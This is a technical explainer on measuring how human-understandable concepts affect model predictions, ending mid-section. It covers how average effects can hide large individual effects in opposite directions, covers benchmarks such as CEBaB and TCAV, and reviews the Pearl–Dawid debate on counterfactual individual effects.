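# Average, subgroup and individual effects of concepts on model predictions

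## How can an average near zero hide large effects in both directions?

A concept is a human-understandable property of an input to a model, such as the food quality described in a restaurant review. The individual concept effect (ICaCE, short for individual causal concept effect) is the change in the model's output for one input when the concept takes a different value and everything else that determines the input stays the same. The average concept effect (CaCE) is the mean of these individual effects over a population of inputs. A conditional concept effect is the mean over only those inputs that share stated features, such as reviews of the same type of restaurant.

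Because the average concept effect is a mean, positive and negative individual effects offset each other. A concept may strongly change a model's prediction on every input, raising it on some and lowering it on others, and still have an average effect of zero. This cancellation is easiest to follow in a model small enough to compute by hand.

### A CV-scoring model

Take a model that scores CVs from 0 to 1 by the rule

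f = 0.5 + 0.3 · C · S

The concept C is 1 if the CV mentions a career break and 0 if it does not. S is the type of job, +1 for one type and −1 for the other. It is part of the background state, which is everything that determines the input apart from the concept change. A CV without a career break scores 0.5 for either type of job. Adding the break changes the score to 0.8 when S is +1 and to 0.2 when S is −1. The individual concept effect is therefore 0.3 · S, which is either +0.3 or −0.3.

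If the two types of job are equally common, the average effect is 0.5 · 0.3 + 0.5 · (−0.3) = 0. The standard deviation of the effects is √(0.5 · 0.3² + 0.5 · 0.3²) = 0.3. No CV in this population has an effect close to the average.

The average effect is exactly zero only if the split is exactly even, but it can be small when the split is slightly uneven. If a share p of the CVs has S = +1, the average effect is 0.3 · (2p − 1) and the standard deviation is 0.6 · √(p(1 − p)). A 55/45 split gives an average of 0.03, a tenth of the size of every individual effect, and a standard deviation of 0.298. An auditor who measures the effect on 100 randomly drawn CVs will most likely report that career breaks make no detectable difference, because the standard error is about 0.03, as large as the average itself. It takes about 400 CVs to put the expected average two standard errors from zero.

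The average effect also changes with the mix of jobs, even if the model doesn't change. If 80% of the CVs have S = +1, the average effect is +0.18, and if 20% do, it is −0.18. A near-zero average therefore depends on both the model and the population, and may not hold for another employer who uses the same model.

Effects that cancel out in the scores may not cancel out in the decisions that people base on them. In the even split, career breaks have an average effect of exactly zero on the score. If an employer shortlists everyone who scores at least 0.6, nobody gets through without a career break and half of the candidates get through with one, so the average effect on shortlisting is +50 percentage points. If the cut-off is 0.4, everyone gets through without a break and only half do with one, so the average effect is −50 points.

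Statisticians have long distinguished an average effect of zero from the absence of any individual effect. Ding (2014), in *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference*, contrasts Jerzy Neyman's hypothesis that the average effect is zero with Ronald Fisher's hypothesis that the effect on every individual is zero. Fisher's hypothesis implies Neyman's, but Neyman's does not imply Fisher's. In the CV model with an even split, for example, the average effect is zero even though every CV is affected. Ding also shows that in many realistic randomized experiments, researchers can reject Neyman's hypothesis yet fail to reject Fisher's, even though Fisher's is the stronger hypothesis. Failing to reject Fisher's hypothesis is therefore weak evidence that individual effects are absent.

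### Interaction and saturation

Individual effects can differ across inputs because of interaction, where the effect of one concept depends on the value of another, or because of saturation, where a probability already near 0 or 1 can't get much closer to that limit. In a model with two classes, only interaction can reverse the sign of an effect.

The CV model contains nothing but interaction. A slightly more general version shows when interaction leads to cancellation:

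f = a + b · C + d · C · S

The individual effect is now b + d · S. With b = 0.2 and d = 0.1, the effects are 0.3 and 0.1. They differ but do not cancel, and the average of 0.2 at least has the right sign for everyone. The signs differ only when d is larger than b in absolute value, meaning that the part of the effect that depends on the job is larger than the part that does not.

Splitting the CVs by type of job would reveal the two effects, since the conditional concept effects are +0.3 and −0.3. But the analyst has to know which feature to split on. If the analyst splits by length of CV, and length is unrelated to type of job, both groups average zero again. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) stress in their review of the field, *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, that a conditional average is still a mean over everyone who shares the stated features, and does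 not identify any one individual's contrast. Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Beyond Conditional Average Effects*, give an example in which the modifying variable is unobserved. Among people with the same observed features, the individual effect is 1 + U, where U follows a standard normal distribution. The conditional average is 1, but about 16% of the group have a negative effect.

Saturation comes from the last step of a classifier. A two-class model usually computes a logit, the logarithm of the odds, and converts it to a probability with an S-shaped curve. Suppose a concept change adds 1 to the logit of every input. An input that starts at a probability of 0.5 moves to 0.731, a gain of 0.231. An input that starts at 0.95 moves to 0.981, a gain of 0.031. If half of the inputs start at each of these points, the average effect on the probability is 0.131, with a standard deviation of 0.100.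 All of this variation comes from the curve, since the logit shift is the same for every input. Because the curve rises everywhere, a positive logit shift raises every input's probability, so the effects differ in size but do not cancel in the average.

Whether effects look heterogeneous can therefore depend on the scale. *An interpretable neural network-based non-proportional odds model for ordinal regression* (2023) describes a drawback of each scale. The effect of a small change on a probability is the coefficient times the slope of the logistic curve, and that slope goes to zero in the tails. On the probability scale, nearly every effect in the tails shrinks towards zero whatever the coefficient, which hides real differences between coefficients. On the logit scale, the same coefficients tend to look more important than they are.

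With three or more classes, the earlier point about signs no longer holds. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of synthetic texts, includes a task in which models classify CVs as weak, qualified or outstanding. A hypothetical concept change adds 0 to the logit of "weak", 1 to that of "qualified" and 2 to that of "outstanding" for every CV. The classifier computes probabilities by exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by their total, so the change multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 2.718 and 7.389 and then rescales them to add up to 1. The table shows the results for two invented CVs.

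| | Weak | Qualified | Outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV A, before | 0.800 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| CV A, after | 0.507 | 0.259 | 0.234 |
| CV B, before | 0.234 | 0.259 | 0.507 |
| CV B, after | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.800 |
| Average effect | −0.239 | 0 | +0.239 |

The probability of "qualified" rises by 0.109 for CV A and falls by 0.109 for CV B, although both received the same shift. A class's probability rises when its multiplier exceeds the average multiplier across classes, weighted by their starting probabilities. The multiplier for "qualified" is 2.718. For CV A the average is only 1.577, because most of the starting probability is in "weak", and "qualified" gains from that class. For CV B the average is 4.685, and "qualified" loses more probability to "outstanding" than it gains from "weak".

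Ordered regression models, which use thresholds to divide a single underlying score into ordered levels, have the same property. *Behavioral acceptance of automated vehicles* (2023), a study of travellers' attitudes, notes that the sign of a coefficient determines the direction of change in probability only for the highest and lowest levels. For the levels in between, one has to compute the effect on each probability.

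This kind of cancellation disappears if we replace the three probabilities with a single expected position on the scale. If "weak" is 0, "qualified" is 1 and "outstanding" is 2, the expected position rises by 0.477 for both CVs. Using only the most probable label is riskier. CV A stays "weak" and CV B stays "outstanding", so both effects come out as zero. *CEBaB* (Abraham et al., 2022), a benchmark of restaurant reviews that crowdworkers edited one concept at a time, defines concept effects as vectors over classes but uses the most probable star rating for its main table of average effects. For a BERT classifier, changing the food from negative to positive raised that rating by 1.90 stars on average. This average is easy to read, but it leaves out every shift in probability too small to change the predicted label.

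### Flat curves and the curves behind them

Researchers met the same problem earlier with ordinary numerical features. A partial dependence curve, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, plots a model's average prediction as one feature varies. To draw it, one sets the feature to the same value in every row of the data, leaves the other columns unchanged, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed drawing a separate curve for each row, which they call an individual conditional expectation curve. The partial dependence curve is the mean of these curves.

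Their opening example has the structure of the CV model. They generated 1,000 observations from

Y = 0.2·X₁ − 5·X₂ + 10·X₂·[X₃ ≥ 0] + noise

where the bracket is 1 if X₃ is at least zero and 0 otherwise, and each X is uniform between −1 and 1. The slope of Y in X₂ is −5 when X₃ is negative and +5 when it is not. Half of the observations fall on each side, so the average slope is zero. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a boosted tree model to these data, and its partial dependence curve for X₂ was close to flat, as if X₂ did not matter. The individual curves split into a rising bundle and a falling one.

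Real data from a trial of depression treatments showed a similar but less clean pattern. The 156 patients had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine, and a linear analysis had found no significant difference between the two. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a flexible tree-based model to the patients' scores on a standard depression scale and examined the predicted effect of switching treatment. Because treatment has two values, like a binary concept, each patient's curve has only two points, and the difference between them is the individual effect. The average curve was flat, but the individual effects ranged from −3 to +3 points, almost 20% of the observed range of scores. The model generally predicted better results for married patients on cognitive therapy and for unmarried patients on paroxetine.

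These are effects on the predictions of a model that accounted for about 40% of the variation in the data it was fitted to, and they may not be effects on patients. As a check, Goldstein and colleagues refitted the model to artificial data in which treatment had the same effect on everyone, then placed the real plot among the resulting plots in a line-up of 20. The real plot stood out, which counts as evidence of interaction at the 5% level. The same test on a model of wine quality gave much weaker evidence, because the real plot was easy to confuse with one of the artificial ones.

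Their plots also quickly show whether a feature interacts with others. Without interaction, the individual curves are parallel, since the other features only move them up or down. Curves that cross or diverge indicate interaction, and the standard deviation of their slopes at each point shows where along the feature it occurs. In a model of Boston house prices, the predicted price hardly changed with the average age of homes below about 60 on the age scale. Above that, it rose with age for some districts, including most of those with many rooms per home, and fell for others.

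### Absolute values and signs

Taking absolute values prevents cancellation only if it is done before averaging over inputs. In the CV model with an even split, the mean of the absolute individual effects is 0.3, but the absolute value of the mean effect is 0.

The "absolute causal concept effect" in the appendix to CEBaB has the second form. Abraham and colleagues introduce it to measure the size of a concept's effect regardless of which value changes into which. For each pair of concept values, they average the effects over inputs and take the absolute value, then average the results over the pairs. They explain that changing food from negative to positive has exactly the opposite effect of the reverse change, so without the absolute value the two would cancel in the sum. Effects on different inputs can still cancel, because they are averaged before the absolute value is taken. For the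 career-break concept, the measure is 0 with an even split and 0.03 with the 55/45 split.

An explanation method is a procedure that predicts concept effects. Researchers score its predictions against reference effects, which they measure by running the model on the original and edited inputs. Abraham and colleagues' definition of a method's error on the absolute causal concept effect has a further problem. It takes the absolute value of the method's predictions before averaging over inputs, but takes the absolute value of the reference effects after averaging. Suppose a perfect method correctly predicts +0.3 or −0.3 for every CV. Its predictions average 0.3 in absolute size and the reference quantity is 0, so it receives an error of 0.3, while a method that predicts no effect for any CV receives an error of 0. Taking the absolute value at the same stage on both sides fixes this. The problem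 does not affect their published comparison, because their experiments score individual effects and do not use this measure.

Toker and colleagues rank concepts by overall importance using the absolute value of each concept's average effect, so positive and negative effects can cancel. To measure a model's sensitivity to a concept, they take the absolute value of each individual effect before averaging, which prevents cancellation. A concept like the career break would therefore rank near the bottom even though the model was highly sensitive to it.

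Another way to avoid cancellation is to count how many effects are positive. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a widely used method, does this. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues developed it for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). The user collects examples of a concept, such as striped textures, along with random images, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer of the network. The concept's vector is the direction perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary. For each image of a class, such as zebras, the user computes how fast the "zebra" logit changes as the activations move a small step in that direction. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images for which this sensitivity is positive. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) still defines the score this way.

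The score ignores the size of each sensitivity, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that one could use a measure that takes magnitude into account. If the sensitivity is +0.001 for 90% of the images and −5 for the rest, the score is 0.9, and a reader will conclude that the concept favours the class, even though the mean sensitivity is about −0.5.

The significance test for the score can also miss large effects that cancel out. Any random set of images yields some vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and accept the concept only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5. But a concept with large effects that are positive for half of the images and negative for the other half also scores 0.5, so it would fail this test just as a meaningless concept does. With a 55/45 split, the score would be 0.55, and consistent results over many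 runs could well pass. Counting signs can therefore detect a slight imbalance that a mean might miss, but it doesn't measure how large the effects are.

### Which summaries survive cancellation

The table below compares several summaries of five invented sets of individual effects. In the last row, 95% of the inputs gain 0.02 and 5% lose 0.38. The last two columns contain the positive and negative contributions that Kawakami and Tian propose.

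| Individual effects | Average | Standard deviation | Mean absolute effect | Share positive / negative | Positive contribution | Negative contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% / 0% | 0 | 0 |
| +0.3 for all | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 100% / 0% | 0.3 | 0 |
| ±0.3, split 50/50 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% / 50% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| ±0.3, split 55/45 | 0.03 | 0.298 | 0.3 | 55% / 45% | 0.165 | 0.135 |
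| Many small gains, few large losses | 0 | 0.087 | 0.038 | 95% / 5% | 0.019 | 0.019 |

The first and third rows have the same average but different standard deviations. The standard deviation can miss an important concept, though, because it measures only variation. A concept that adds 0.3 to every score has a standard deviation of zero. The mean absolute effect measures importance but not direction, and it is the same in the second, third and fourth rows. The shares of positive and negative effects show direction but not size. In the last row, they make the concept look beneficial to almost everyone, although each of the few losses is 19 times as large as each gain.

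Kawakami and Tian propose measures that keep both the size and the direction of effects. Their positive contribution is the average of the individual effects with every negative effect counted as zero. Their negative contribution is the average size of the individual effects with every positive effect counted as zero. The average effect is the positive contribution minus the negative contribution. They compare two models that both have an average effect of zero. In one, the individual effects follow a standard normal distribution, and both contributions are about 0.40. In the other, the effect is zero for everyone, so both contributions are zero.

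The positive contribution of 0.15 in the CV model is an average over all CVs. The CVs with a positive effect gain 0.3, but they make up only half of the population. When the outcome is a yes-or-no decision, the two contributions reduce to the shares of cases that the change turns from no to yes and from yes to no. The medical literature calls these shares the benefit rate and the harm rate.

For a single score, reporting the positive and negative contributions separately gives the same information as reporting the average effect and the mean absolute effect. The two contributions add up to the mean absolute effect, and their difference is the average effect. Separating them mainly helps with clarity, because it makes the inputs with negative effects harder to overlook. None of these summaries shows how concentrated the effects are. In the last row of the table, the two contributions are equal,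 though one is spread over 95% of the inputs and the other comes from 5%. A histogram of the individual effects would show this.

When a summary prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling, as the mean absolute effect does, it also prevents random errors from cancelling. If a concept has no effect and each measurement has normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average effect approaches zero as measurements accumulate, while the mean absolute effect approaches 0.08. A large value of such a summary can therefore reflect poor measurement, including noise from careless rewriting of the inputs.

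The summaries also require more data than the average does. An average effect can be estimated from the mean score with the concept and the mean score without it, even if the two means come from different CVs. The separate contributions depend on how the scores with and without the concept pair up within each CV. If the CV model is changed to f = 0.5 + 0.3 · (2C − 1) · S, still with an even split, half of the CVs without a career break score 0.2 and half score 0.8, and the same is true of CVs with one. The two histograms are identical, yet adding a career break changes every CV's score by +0.6 or −0.6.

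Kawakami and Tian can compute the contributions from unpaired data if they assume monotonicity, which means that anyone who scores higher than another individual without the concept also scores at least as high as that individual with it. This assumption is false in the modified CV model, where their formula would return zero for both contributions even though the true value of each is 0.3. They also derive bounds that don't require the assumption. Here the bounds run from 0 to 0.3, so they include the true value but exclude very little.

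Bounds can also be wide on real data. Using insurance records, Kawakami and Tian estimated how a 3-point rise in body mass index affects the yearly medical costs of 30-year-old non-smoking men with one child. The average effect was $357, with a wide confidence interval that included zero. Under the monotonicity assumption, the positive and negative contributions were $508 and $151. Without that assumption, they could be as large as $2,445 and $2,087, so the average could be the difference between two much larger amounts. If each case's scores before and after the change were both available, one could compute the contributions directly, without bounds or the monotonicity assumption.

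## Why can the effect on a single input not simply be observed?

An individual concept effect is the difference between a model's outputs on two inputs, and usually only one of those inputs exists. Medical researchers face a similar problem because they cannot observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. Part of the difficulty disappears with a model, because one can run it again.

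### The missing outcome

The effect of a drug on a patient is the patient's outcome with the drug minus the outcome without it. The patient can't both take the drug and go without it over the same period, so one of the two outcomes is always missing. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Holland writes the effect of a treatment t on an individual u, relative to a control c, as Y_t(u) − Y_c(u), where Y_t(u) and Y_c(u) are the individual's outcomes under each.

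Holland describes two ways around the problem. The statistical one is to estimate an average effect instead of an individual one, by assigning the treatment at random and comparing the two group means. Holland warns that if effects vary widely, this average may be irrelevant to a particular individual, however carefully it is estimated.

Laboratory scientists, like people in daily life, assume instead that the individual stays the same. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on believes they know both outcomes, with and without the flick. This belief requires temporal stability (the response doesn't depend on when it is measured) and causal transience (the first trial doesn't affect the result of the next). If the lamp had already been flickering on its own, the belief would be unfounded. A related assumption, unit homogeneity, is that two different individuals respond identically,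 so one can stand in for the other.

### Running a model twice

A classifier with frozen weights meets both of the light-switch assumptions, because it gives the same output every time it is run on the same text, and earlier texts do not affect later outputs. The assumptions can fail if a provider updates the model between two runs, if a chatbot remembers earlier conversations, or if a language model samples its answers at random. An auditor can check for these failures by running the same input several times, which is not possible with a patient's year of treatment.

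Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* that neural networks are deterministic and open to full inspection, but researchers never observe the counterfactual text, the one that would have arisen from the same background state with a different concept value.

The effect of some changes can be observed directly. Suppose an auditor replaces the name on a CV and leaves every other character alone. If the score is 0.62 with the old name and 0.55 with the new one, the effect of swapping these two names is −0.07. To call this the effect of the applicant's gender or ethnicity, the auditor has to assume that nothing else on the CV would have been different if the applicant's gender or ethnicity were different, and that another pair of names would have given a similar result.

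There is more than one way to edit a text to change an abstract concept. One review in the CEBaB benchmark begins "The food was average, but the service was terrible", and most crowdworkers labelled it negative about the food. A crowdworker who was asked to make it positive about the food changed "average" to "above average". "Superb" would also have met the instruction, and a classifier may well score it higher. The auditor can run the model on both versions and measure exactly how much each one changes the prediction, but those measurements don't show which version this diner would have written after a better meal.

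Wu and colleagues use two kinds of substitute for the missing text. One is a human edit of the original, which gave them 19,684 pairs for training their explanation method. The other is a different review that has the desired value for the target concept and matches the original on the other labelled concepts, which gave them 74,574 pairs. Sampled reviews are easier to obtain, but they rely on unit homogeneity, the assumption that two diners whose reviews have the same labels are interchangeable. The sampled review may differ from the original in length, tone and type of restaurant, any of which could change the score.

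### What the ICaCE formula holds fixed

Abraham and colleagues define the individual concept effect of changing a concept C from c to c′ as

ICaCE = E[ N(x) | do(C = c′, U = u) ] − N(x_u)

N(x) is the model's output for text x, x_u is the review the diner actually wrote, and E is an average. The "do" means setting the values by intervention instead of looking for reviews that happen to have them. Here u is the diner's experience of the restaurant, which influences the wording of the review but does not fully determine it, so u is narrower than a background state that includes everything behind the text. Wu and colleagues give the circumstances of writing a separate variable, v.

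The formula thus compares an average over all the reviews that the diner might have written with the output for one review. An invented example shows what follows from this. A diner may write in one of three styles, all equally likely, and the model gives these probabilities of a positive rating:

| Style | Food good | Food bad |
|---|---|---|
| Terse | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Plain | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Warm | 0.90 | 0.40 |
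| Average | 0.80 | 0.30 |

If the food was good and the diner wrote the terse review, the formula gives an effect of 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 for changing the food to bad. The effect is −0.50 for the plain review and −0.60 for the warm one. Within each style, however, the change lowers the probability by exactly 0.50. The three effects differ only because the formula subtracts each review's starting probability from the same value, 0.30.

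A null change, from c to c, shows the problem. The food stays good, so the effect should be zero, but the formula gives 0.80 − 0.70 = +0.10 for the terse review and −0.10 for the warm one. These values average to zero over the three styles, so they do not distort the average concept effect, but they add spurious heterogeneity. The standard deviation of the effects is 0.08, and it would be zero if the style were held fixed.

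In practice, Abraham and colleagues replace the average with the output for one rewritten review. If the diner wrote that review from scratch, in a newly chosen style, the measured effect could be anything from −0.70 to −0.30. An editor who keeps the style and changes only the food gets −0.50 every time, and a null edit, which leaves the text unchanged, gives exactly zero. A careful edit therefore measures something slightly different from the formula, and arguably better. Wu and colleagues' notation matches such an edit more closely, because their counterfactual text keeps both u and v fixed.

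Even with both fixed, a text alone does not determine its individual effect, since the same text can come from several background states. For example, two diners might each write "Great food." The first had nothing else to report and, after a bad meal, would have written "Terrible food." The second also liked the staff and, after a bad meal, would have added praise for them to soften the complaint. If the model scores the shared review 0.90 and the two alternatives 0.20 and 0.45, the individual effects are −0.70 and −0.45. If 60% of the people who write this review are like the first diner, the average effect given the text is −0.60. An explanation method that uses only the text may predict this average perfectly and still be wrong about both diners.

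### Abduction, action and prediction

Working out the effect for one diner, rather than the average, requires inferring the background state. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a three-step procedure for working out such individual effects. Abduction infers the background state from what actually happened, action sets the concept to its new value, and prediction works out the result with the background state unchanged.

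Pearl (2000) uses Ohm's law as a simple case in *Comment*, a reply to the statistician Philip Dawid. Voltage equals current times resistance. If a current of 2 amps goes with 10 volts, the resistance is 5 ohms (abduction). Setting the current to 3 amps (action) then gives 15 volts (prediction). Nobody can pass both currents through the resistor at once, but the unobserved voltage can still be calculated.

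The same steps work for an invented model of CVs and their scores:

E = u · (1 − 0.25 · C)

f = 0.3 + 0.04 · E − 0.1 · C

C is 1 if the applicant took a career break and 0 otherwise. E is the years of experience on the CV, and u is the years the applicant would have without a break. If the applicant took a break, E is three quarters of u. The model's score f rises with experience and falls by 0.1 if the CV mentions a break.

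An applicant without a break has 12 years of experience and a score of 0.78.

- Abduction: since C = 0 and E = 12, u must be 12.
- Action: set C to 1.
- Prediction: E becomes 12 · 0.75 = 9, and the score becomes 0.3 + 0.36 − 0.1 = 0.56.

The individual effect is −0.22. For an applicant with 4 years of experience, the same steps give −0.14. Abduction accounts for the difference, because a career break takes more years of experience from the more experienced applicant. If an auditor only inserted a mention of a break and left the years of experience unchanged, the effect would be −0.10 for both applicants. This is the correct effect of the edit, but it omits the part of the concept's effect that passes through experience.

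Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, describes the calculation for deterministic models in general as replacing the equation that normally sets the concept with the chosen value, then solving the remaining equations with u unchanged. The answer is exact if the equations are right and either the evidence leaves only one possible u or every possible u gives the same result. If the CV had read "ten years or more", u might be 10, 12 or 14, and the effect would be −0.20, −0.22 or −0.24 respectively. Abduction would then give a probability for each value of u.

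The more serious obstacle is that the equations may be unknown, and we can't always infer them from data on outcomes. Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, shows this with the choice of whether to take aspirin for a headache. Let the (log) duration of the headache be μ₁ + E₁ with aspirin and μ₀ + E₀ without it, where μ₁ and μ₀ are averages and E₁ and E₀ are personal deviations with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ. The individual effect is μ₁ − μ₀ + E₁ − E₀, and its standard deviation is σ · √(2(1 − ρ)). With σ = 1, this is 0 if ρ is 1, about 1.41 if ρ is 0, and 2 if ρ is −1. So aspirin may affect everyone equally or affect people very differently, depending on ρ. We can observe only one of the two deviations for each headache, and Dawid concludes that data can never identify ρ.

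For a text classifier, this obstacle affects only one of two steps. The step from text to score needs no estimated equation, because one can run the model. But the step from a diner's experience to a written review is as opaque as the process in the headache example.

### What unpaired data can tell

Suppose an auditor has two random samples of CVs, one with career breaks and one without, and no CV appears in both versions. The model accepts a share p1 of the CVs with a break and a share p0 of those without. The auditor wants to know for what share of CVs adding a career break would change the decision from rejection to acceptance.

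With a yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no decision, every CV belongs to one of the four types that Pearl lists in *Comment*:

| Type | Without the concept | With the concept | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rejected | no | no | r |
| Switched to positive | no | yes | g |
| Switched to negative | yes | no | l |
| Always accepted | yes | yes | s |

The auditor knows only that p1 = g + s and p0 = l + s. Subtracting gives g − l = p1 − p0, so g is at least p1 − p0, and it can't be below zero. Since g is part of p1, it can't exceed p1. It is also part of 1 − p0, the share rejected without the concept, so it can't exceed that either. Hence

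max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ g ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)

If p1 and p0 are both 0.5, g lies between 0 and 0.5, and l equals g. The career break could therefore change anywhere from none of the decisions to all of them, with equal shares switching in each direction. More CVs would not narrow this range, because it comes from the missing pairs and not from sampling error. The bounds are tighter when the rates are close to 0 or 1. If the model accepts 90% of CVs with or without a break, at most 10% can switch in each direction.

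Conditioning on features can narrow the bounds. The auditor computes the bounds within each group and then averages them. The next table shows three ways to split the population with rates of 0.5 and 0.5 into two equal groups.

| What the feature predicts | Group A: p1, p0 | Group B: p1, p0 | Overall share switched to positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 to 50% |
| The decision | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0 to 10% |
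| The effect | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 40 to 50% |

A feature that predicts the decision lowers the upper bound, since few CVs in either group could switch. A feature that predicts the effect raises the lower bound. If the features fully determine the decision with and without the concept, every rate is 0 or 1 and the two bounds are equal. Splitting the CVs into groups never widens the bounds in principle, but rates estimated from small groups are noisier.

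People's own choices can also serve as evidence. In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) invent a trial in which 49% of men survive a disease with a drug and 21% without it. The figures for women are almost the same. The trial alone shows only that the drug saves between 28% and 49% of men. They then add a survey of patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. In the survey, 70% of men took it, and the survival rate was 70% both for men who took it and for men who did not.

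70% of men survive when they choose freely, but only 21% would survive if nobody took the drug, so the drug must save at least 49% of men. No more than 49% survive with the drug, so the share it saves is exactly 49%. Subtracting the average effect of 28 points leaves 21% whom the drug kills. A woman whom the drug saves must either have taken it and survived or have avoided it and died, and only 27.9% of women in the survey fit either description. Since the trial showed a gain of 27.9 points for women, the drug saves exactly that share of them and kills none.

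This reasoning assumes that the drug works the same way whether a patient chooses it or a trial assigns it. Mueller and Pearl also chose their numbers so that the bounds would meet. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) extends such bounds to treatments and outcomes with more than two values, which many concepts have. One of its examples combines experimental and observational data on four educational interventions with three possible outcomes. The probability of one combination of actual and counterfactual outcomes lies between 1.25% and 36.3%, a range too wide to be of much use.

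A language model that samples its answers may accept a CV on one run and reject the same CV on the next. Beckers argues that if a causal model already includes every cause and some randomness remains, the outcomes under different settings must be independent of each other. If the language model accepts a CV half the time, with or without a break, the probability of a yes with the break and a no without it would then be 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25. But if the software draws its random numbers from a recorded seed, the auditor can reuse the seed, which makes the language model deterministic again.

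With paired inputs, the auditor does not need the bounds and can count how many CVs belong to each of the four types. The remaining uncertainty comes from sampling error and any doubt about whether the second version of each CV is the right one.

### The dispute over unobservable effects

Statisticians and computer scientists have argued for more than two decades about whether unobservable effects should guide decisions. In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) objects that conclusions may depend on assumptions about such effects that no one can check against evidence. He considers counterfactual arguments "unnecessary and potentially misleading" for predicting what an action will do.

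Dawid's aspirin example shows why knowing individual effects might be unnecessary. Someone with a headache needs to know how long it is likely to last with aspirin and how long without, and then chooses the prospect they prefer. The correlation ρ between the two durations doesn't affect this choice, however much they dislike long headaches, because it doesn't change either prospect.

Pearl replies that counterfactuals are shorthand for ordinary scientific predictions. Some of the assumptions behind them are testable. For instance, comparing experimental with observational data can refute monotonicity, which here means that the treatment harms nobody. Pearl also argues that a conclusion about individual effects can be tested through its practical consequences, and that a mistake is harmless if it has none. To find out whether aspirin cured someone's last headache, Pearl suggests following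 people through repeated headaches and checking whether those whom aspirin seemed to help before benefit more than average in future.

Pearl acknowledges that this test depends on people staying the same from one headache to the next. It works for recurring complaints but not for death, the outcome in Mueller and Pearl's example, so the dilemma is less decisive than it looks.

Mueller and Pearl use another invented drug to argue that individual effects matter in practice. In a trial, 10% of patients die with the drug and 10% die without it. The drug may have no effect on anyone's survival, or it may save 10% and kill a different 10%. If it also relieves pain, Mueller and Pearl expect everyone to accept it in the first case, but they expect patients with mild pain to refuse it in the second, because it kills one person in ten. On Dawid's approach, a patient should take the drug in both cases,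 because it relieves pain and the patient's risk of dying is 10% with or without it.

The disagreement is over whether a death that the drug causes should count for more than a death that it could have prevented. If the two count equally, only the average effect matters; otherwise, the share of people the drug saves and the share it kills matter separately. Among Mueller and Pearl's men, the drug saves 49% and kills 21%. If each death from the drug counts three times as much as a life saved, the balance is 49 − 63 = −14, so doctors would withhold the drug, and 28 more men in every 100 would die.

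*Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) makes the general form of this objection, which is that when the outcome is death, a counterfactual policy will usually lead to more deaths than one based on the predicted results of each treatment. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), Dawid and Senn call the proposals of Pearl and others "dangerously misguided". A defender could answer that medicine already treats causing a death as worse than failing to prevent one. The dispute is then about ethics, and better data would not resolve it.

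Another part of the dispute is about which data each analysis was given. Mueller and Pearl have argued that only a counterfactual analysis can detect certain harmful treatments. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) replies that Mueller and Pearl used the survey data in the counterfactual analysis but not in the rival one. It proves that the two approaches always agree about harm when they are given the same information, under Mueller and Pearl's own minimal assumptions.

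The figures for men confirm this. Of all men, 70% would choose the drug, and 70% of those survive on it. They account for all of the 49% of men who survive with the drug, so none of the other men would survive on it. By the same reasoning, none of the men who would choose the drug would survive without it, whereas 70% of the others would. The drug's average effect on survival is therefore +70 percentage points among men who want it and −70 among men who don't. A doctor could discover the danger by asking patients what they would choose and comparing ordinary subgroup averages. Mueller and Pearl are right that the trial hid a serious harm, but the survey reveals it even without counterfactual reasoning.

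Several of Dawid's objections lose their force when one can rerun the system under study. Dawid (2014) accepts that an equation with a fixed background state can describe something real in the "very special situation of complete determinism", and a frozen classifier with deterministic output meets that condition. Beckers likewise names computer programs, including AI systems, as cases where people can list all the causes because they built the system. When the edit is exact, one can observe both outputs for each input and calculate their correlation across inputs, which no trial of aspirin could do for outcomes with and without the drug.

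Dawid also separates predicting the effects of an action from finding the cause of something that has already happened, as courts must when they assign blame. For the second task, Dawid concedes that some counterfactual reasoning seems unavoidable. Similarly, Abraham and colleagues chose individual effects because they wanted to know what caused a model's output for an actual input. For example, the average effect of career breaks does not tell a rejected applicant whether their own career break led to the rejection.

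The objection about untestable assumptions still applies to the writing of the text. Nobody can repeat a diner's evening with worse food and collect a second review, so a claim about the effect of food quality on that diner's rating depends on someone's judgement of what the diner would have written. Researchers can avoid this by having a language model write both texts under recorded conditions, as Toker and colleagues do, but they are then studying synthetic texts.

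The argument about decisions holds whether or not individual effects can be observed. Suppose an employer is deciding whether to delete career breaks from CVs before scoring them, and cares only about how many applicants reach the shortlist. The employer would need the average effect on shortlisting even with a perfect record of the effect on every CV.

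## How much of the measured variation is noise from imperfect edits?

When people or language models rewrite a text to change one concept, they often change other things too, such as its length, tone or typing errors. If those changes affect the predictions of the model under study, the measured effects vary more across inputs than the true effects do. Most of the measured variation can then be noise, even if the average effect is accurate.

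### Three sources of variation

The measured effect for input i has three parts:

dᵢ = τᵢ + eᵢ + sᵢ

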